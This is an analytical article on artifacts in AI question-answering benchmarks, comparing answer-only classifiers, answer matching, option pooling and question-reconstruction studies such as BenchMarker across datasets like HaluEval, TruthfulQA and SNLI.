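The six features also separate right from wrong answers in other benchmarks, to very different degrees. This table gives the AUC for those whose writers are known from the discussion above:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the text that the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | A language model wrote the false answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | A language model wrote the false answers | 0.821 |
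| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's authors | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Crowdworkers | 0.591 |
| FEVER | Annotators | 0.578 |
| Adversarial NLI | Crowdworkers, trying to fool a model | 0.559 |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 0.542 |
| PIQA | Crowdworkers | 0.509 |

Crowdworkers wrote none of the three benchmarks that leak most, so strong stylistic cues can occur without crowdwork. But the table shouldn't be read as a ranking of writers, because Namjoo and colleagues designed the features with TruthfulQA in mind. For instance, the features can't detect that "sleeping" is a sign of contradiction in SNLI, and a classifier that sees the words finds far more leakage in that dataset.

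HaluEval is the most extreme case. ChatGPT wrote the benchmark's false answers on request, and a filter then selected the most difficult ones (*HaluEval*, 2023). The filter evidently did not remove the large difference in length between true and false answers, since Turner and Kurzeja found that calling every answer longer than 27 characters false is right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5, given the question and the relevant background knowledge, was right 62.6% of the time.

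Length can help detect false answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested ways of detecting false answers that Llama and Mistral models had given to ordinary factual questions, and simple rules based on length often did as well as much more sophisticated detectors. This is partly because a common grading method compares an answer's wording with a short reference, and so penalises long answers even when they are right. Real false answers may also tend to be somewhat longer. In HaluEval, though, the difference in length is so large that a detector can rely on length alone.

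The flaw has since spread to HaluBench, which took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items unchanged from HaluEval QA. On those items, the six features reach an AUC of 0.971. Shortening TruthfulQA doesn't remove the flaw either. A widely used set of 100 of its questions, chosen to predict a model's score on the full test, has an AUC of 0.702, nearly the same as the full test.

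## Does success without the question prove that a benchmark is flawed?

A program that finds the right answer without the question must have used something in the answers, but not necessarily the writers' habits. It may recognise which answer is true, or infer the question from the answers. Chandak and colleagues see answer-only success as evidence that multiple choice measures the wrong thing. Nishant Balepur, Rachel Rudinger and their co-authors argue that some of this success comes from skills a test ought to reward. Rudinger also co-wrote the study by Poliak and colleagues that ran hypothesis-only classifiers on ten datasets, so this side of the dispute does not oppose testing models on partial inputs.

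### Choosing an answer and producing one

Chandak and colleagues argue that choosing the correct answer in a multiple-choice test is a different and easier task than answering a question without options. When people use a language model, they ask a question and the model has to produce an answer, which can be any of the correct ones. In a multiple-choice test, the model only has to tell one correct answer from the wrong ones listed with it. For example, DeepSeek V3 picked the right option for one MMLU-Pro question but answered the same question wrongly without the options.

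Their main evidence is the fine-tuned classifier described above. Without the questions, it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 34% on SuperGPQA, where chance is 10%. Experts wrote SuperGPQA with the help of language models. On MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test about images, the classifier scored 51% with neither the question nor the image.

On this view, if a benchmark is meant to measure how well a model answers questions, it doesn't matter whether the classifier used style or knowledge, because the options supplied information that a user would not have given.

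### Answer matching

Their remedy is to take the options away:

1. Give the model only the question and let it answer freely.
2. Give a second model the question, this answer and the reference answer.
3. Have the second model decide whether the two answers mean the same thing.

In answer matching, a second language model compares an answer with a reference, so it doesn't need to know the correct answer itself. The more common practice is to ask a language model to judge an answer without a reference.

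Chandak and colleagues tested the method on MATH, a set of mathematics problems for which a rule-based program can check free answers reliably. They compared several ways of grading Qwen2.5-7B with this program's verdicts, using Scott's π:

π = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two graders would agree if they marked answers "right" or "wrong" at random, at their average rates. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

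| How the model was graded | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Free answer, which DeepSeek V3 compared with the reference | 0.98 |
| Free answer, which a small Qwen3 model (1.7 billion parameters) compared with the reference | 0.97 |
| Free answer, which DeepSeek V3 judged without a reference | 0.72 |
| Accepting the right option and rejecting every wrong one, each shown separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
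| Choosing the option the model finds most probable after the question | 0.07 |

About 85% of the grading errors in ordinary multiple choice favoured the model, which chose the right option for a problem it couldn't solve without the options. Since about 52% of its free answers were right, a π of 0.26 implies that the two formats gave different results on roughly a third of the problems. Out of every 100 problems, the model would have gained credit for about 29 that it got wrong when answering freely.

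Cues in the options don't account for all 29. Blind guessing among four options would get about 12 of the 48 unsolved problems right. Chandak and colleagues also observed that models usually solve a multiple-choice problem without using the options first, then try again if their result isn't listed. The format would give models this advantage even if the writing contained no cues to the answer. The comparison therefore supports their argument about producing answers better than it supports any claim about artifacts.

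For questions answered in words, the researchers hand-graded free-form answers to MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When recent models graded by comparing answers with a reference, their grades matched the human grades about as well as two people's grades matched each other. Models that graded without a reference did worse, and more than 80% of the strongest ones' errors were wrong answers marked correct.

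Changing the format lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20%, with the best model at 60%. It also altered the ranking of 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose, while R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro. Chandak and colleagues suggest that the models that rose had been optimised for chat, where they must write their own answers. The new ranking doesn't show that the models that fell had been using cues.

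Answer matching costs no more than multiple choice, mainly because models write longer responses when they are given options. But many questions need their options. "Which of these is a renewable resource?" has dozens of good answers, and the answer "wind" would not match the reference answer "trees". Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had one correct answer, which removed more than half of the data and shifted the rest towards science and mathematics. They also excluded translation, summarisation, theorem proving and coding, where correct answers can differ too much for a single reference. They did not test whether a model could raise its score by giving vague or multiple answers, and they suggest also reporting multiple-choice scores as a safeguard.

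The method also cannot repair SNLI or MultiNLI. In those datasets, the sentence a crowdworker wrote is part of what the model must judge, so there are no options to remove.

### Mixing the options

A newer proposal keeps the options but makes eliminating bad ones less helpful. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, combine the options for several questions about the same passage into one list and ask the model to choose an answer to each question from it. Five questions with four options each give a list of 20, which lowers the chance of guessing all five answers from about one in 1,000 to one in 1.9 million.

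On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, pooling lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 95.5% to 92.3% and that of Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. The loss was largest for weak models. Eltahir and colleagues interpret it as credit that models had earned in ordinary multiple choice by eliminating options. Some models also switched ranks. For instance, gpt-oss-120b led Gemma 3 12B by 3.5 points with separate options but trailed it by 2.1 with pooled ones.

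The longer list was not the cause. When the researchers kept 20 options but replaced every wrong one with a correct answer from an unrelated group, all the text models did at least as well as in ordinary multiple choice.

Pooling should also weaken stylistic cues, although the study did not measure this. A program that recognised every right answer by its style, without reading the questions, would score 100% in ordinary multiple choice. In a pool of five questions, it could find the five right answers but not tell which question each belongs to, so it would score 20%. That is still four times the score from guessing, so pooling would not remove the cue entirely.

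### Success through skill

A model may succeed without the question by reconstructing it from the options. *Artifacts or Abduction*, by Balepur and colleagues, tested this by having a model write a question to fit the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this worked about as well as choosing directly from the options. Replacing the models' questions with random ones from the test lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 pairings of model and dataset, so the models were using the questions they wrote.

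The researchers examined 50 right and 50 wrong answers that LLaMA-2 had given to ARC questions in this way. Among the right answers, 43 came with a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of those questions had the same meaning as the original. None of the questions that came with wrong answers matched the original in meaning. When the guessed question was answerable but different from the original, a person who answered it as well as possible scored only 29%, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. Balepur and colleagues concluded that the models did reconstruct questions, but that this could not explain all of their success.

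*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* returned to the problem in 2025 with 12 newer models and 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA. Every model beat chance without the questions, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. These models could write out their reasoning before answering, so the researchers read 180 such traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B and sorted the strategies into five kinds:

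| Strategy | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | The option about needing energy to survive is a universal truth |
| Eliminating false options | Spiders eat insects, not grass |
| Noticing a pattern | Three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Guessing the question | It probably asks how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

The study regards only the last as a clear way around the test. The others use knowledge or reasoning that a question might reasonably require, as when a student with partial knowledge makes an informed guess. On ARC, traces with shallow cues were more likely to end in a wrong answer (p = 0.002). When the model guessed the missing question, its guess matched the original in 83% of cases where it had chosen the right answer and 9% where it had chosen a wrong one. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

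The gap between 83% and 9% could arise because models succeed by reconstructing the question, or because they choose an answer first and then make up a question to fit it. In one ARC item, the options are oil, coal, trees and aluminum. In the trace, the model considers two possible questions, which resource is renewable and which is a metal, and settles on trees because the first seemed more common. A model that chose trees because of some quirk in the wording, and then made up a question to justify it, would also arrive at the question about renewable resources, so its guess would match. If it had wrongly chosen aluminum, its question would be about metals and would not match. In the same study's regression, attempting to guess the question did not predict success (p = 0.91), which is a reason for some caution about how much the guessing helps.

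Cues that look shallow are not always stylistic. Another ARC item asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, and offers a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, Gemini switched to the bottle, which was wrong. An examiner could fix this item by choosing options of the same kind, without changing the writing style.

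#### How far can the traces be trusted?

A model's written reasoning may not describe what determined its answer, so the researchers ran three checks. Models gave the same answer with and without reasoning far more often than chance would predict. GPT-5 correctly identified the chosen option from the reasoning trace more than 90% of the time. The researchers also planted oddities in 42 ARC questions, such as a duplicate of the right answer or the option "banana" among the goals of a scientific study. In every case, the models either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer.

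None of these checks would detect a subtle cue. A trace that ends by naming an option will agree with the model's choice, whatever led to that choice. A banana is also much easier to notice than a small difference in length or tone. A model can favour longer options without writing "longer" in its trace. The study treats the traces as "soft evidence".

Without the question, longer reasoning barely improved the models' accuracy. GPT-5 Mini wrote much longer traces at higher reasoning settings, but its accuracy rose only slightly. One would expect a larger gain if success depended on inferring the missing question step by step. However, longer reasoning also made little difference when the question was visible, so this result doesn't strongly favour one explanation.

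### Do models use the question when they have it?

A benchmark can contain cues that let a classifier predict its answers without the models it tests relying on them. The clearest demonstration is the premise-editing experiment by Srikanth and Rudinger mentioned above. RoBERTa scored 70% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences, so it could have relied heavily on cues in the hypothesis. In one item's premise, a girl walks an ox through a green field, so the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert is a contradiction. In the edited premise, she rides the ox in the Sahara, which makes the same hypothesis an entailment.

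RoBERTa labelled 73% of the 300 edited SNLI items correctly, on average. FastText, which was also given both sentences but mostly counts words, labelled 16% correctly. RoBERTa's accuracy was between 76% and 90% on five of the six kinds of label change but only 42% when a neutral item became an entailment, so the paper's statement that accuracy was consistently above 70% overstates the result. Disputed labels probably account for some of the errors. One author edited the premises and the other labelled them without seeing the intended label. Their Cohen's kappa of 0.78 corresponds to agreement on about 85% of the items.

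The paper concludes that a high answer-only score is a warning sign that a model could be ignoring the context, but not proof that it is. Feng and colleagues had already shown that a low score doesn't prove a dataset is free of artifacts.

*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* made the experiment easy enough to run on ten datasets by pairing each hypothesis with a premise from a random other item instead of editing premises by hand. The two sentences are almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". GPT-3 switched less often as the number of solved examples in its prompt grew, even though its ordinary accuracy improved. Solved examples may therefore teach a prompted model to rely on cues, much as fine-tuning can.

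One multiple-choice result in *Test-Time Reasoners* weakens the paper's own argument. When GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R answered SuperGPQA directly, they scored about the same with and without the question. The paper acknowledges that their scores with the question may have come from cues in the options. The question helped noticeably more when the models reasoned before answering.

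### Sorting shortcuts from skill

*BenchMarker* uses its question-guessing step to separate the two kinds of success automatically. It reports a shortcut only if GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, by majority, choose the right answer and a judge model finds that the guessed question doesn't match the original. Balepur and colleagues ran it on 12 benchmarks, including these:

| Benchmark | Who wrote the options | Solved without the question | Solved, but question not guessed |
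|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The benchmark's authors | 83% | 6% |
| HellaSwag | People (right) and a model (wrong) | 84% | 14% |
| ARC | Examiners | 55% | 6% |
| MMLU | Examiners | 49% | 9% |
| PIQA | Crowdworkers | 88% | 20% |
| Social IQA | Crowdworkers | 52% | 23% |
| OpenBookQA | Crowdworkers | 51% | 21% |
| AQuA | Examiners | 22% | 20% |

(The 12% given for MMLU in the comparison with MMLU-Pro matches the result for GPT-5 alone. These figures use a majority of the three models.)

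The rule is too lenient on TruthfulQA, so the drop from 83% to 6% probably overstates how much answer-only scores exaggerate the problem. On the item about water and wine, Turner's odd-one-out trick finds the right answer without using any facts. But all four options mention turning water into wine, so any capable model can also guess the question, and *BenchMarker* would then clear the item. The models guess the question after they have answered, so a correct guess doesn't show that they used it to choose their answer. The judge also accepts a guessed question as a match if someone who could answer it could probably answer the original.

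On AQuA, the rule is too strict. The models solved 22% of its mathematics questions, and guessing among the five options would solve 20%. Since nobody can reconstruct a word problem from five numbers, the rule classifies nearly every lucky guess as a shortcut.

People checked 271 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 82% of them. But they assessed only whether the guessed question matched the original, so their agreement supports the judge's matching decisions but doesn't test the assumption that a mismatch means a shortcut.

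Removing the flagged items did not change the ranking of ten models or move any model's score by more than half a point. This is reassuring, but the test was not very sensitive. The models' scores ranged from 53% to 88%, and their ranking also stayed the same when the researchers removed equally many items at random. Models that could read the question did not score higher on the flagged items. On TruthfulQA, they scored much lower (60%, compared with 78% on the rest), perhaps because items whose questions are hard to guess also tend to be unusual or unclear.

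The figure of 83% occurs three times in this dispute, each time with a different meaning:

| Source | What the 83% measures |
|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | Pairs in the new two-option TruthfulQA in which a fine-tuned model chose the true answer |
| *Test-Time Reasoners* | Guessed questions that matched the original, among ARC items the models answered correctly |
| *BenchMarker* | Items in the original TruthfulQA that most of three prompted models answered correctly |

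### What would settle the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what a benchmark is for, which no experiment can settle. Someone who wants to know how well a model answers users' questions should prefer free-form answers, because users don't supply options. Someone who wants to test knowledge of law may not mind that a model can recognise a phrase from the Civil Code among the options in Ovcharov's exam. But neither would count picking an answer for its length or tone as knowledge, so stylistic cues are a flaw on both views.

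The two sides also test models without the question in different ways. Chandak's side fine-tunes a model on the options, which can expose leaks that prompting misses, as it did in MMLU-Pro and GoldenSwag. Balepur's side mostly prompts models, which is closer to how people use benchmarks, but a strong model may then succeed because of its knowledge. Chandak and colleagues concede, citing a 2024 paper by Balepur and Rudinger, that a model given both the question and the options need not use the shortcut of answering from the options alone.

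An experiment can test whether models follow cues in the answer options even when they can see the question. Researchers could keep each item's options and write a new question that makes a different option right, as Srikanth and Rudinger did with premises. They would need two groups of items, one where a fine-tuned classifier finds the original answer from the options alone and one where it can't, and would then test current models with the new questions visible. Suppose a model gets 60 of the new questions wrong in each group. With three wrong options per question, about 20 of those errors should fall on the original answer if the model isn't biased toward it. If 40 do in the first group and only 20 in the second, the model is still following the cue.

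A second step would separate style from knowledge. Someone who hasn't seen the question and doesn't know which option is right would paraphrase all the options to a similar length and tone, and researchers would then retrain the classifier. If its accuracy on MMLU fell from 39% to about 25%, the examiners' wording had revealed the answers. If it stayed near 39%, the classifier was mostly using the content of the options, and better writing would not fix that.
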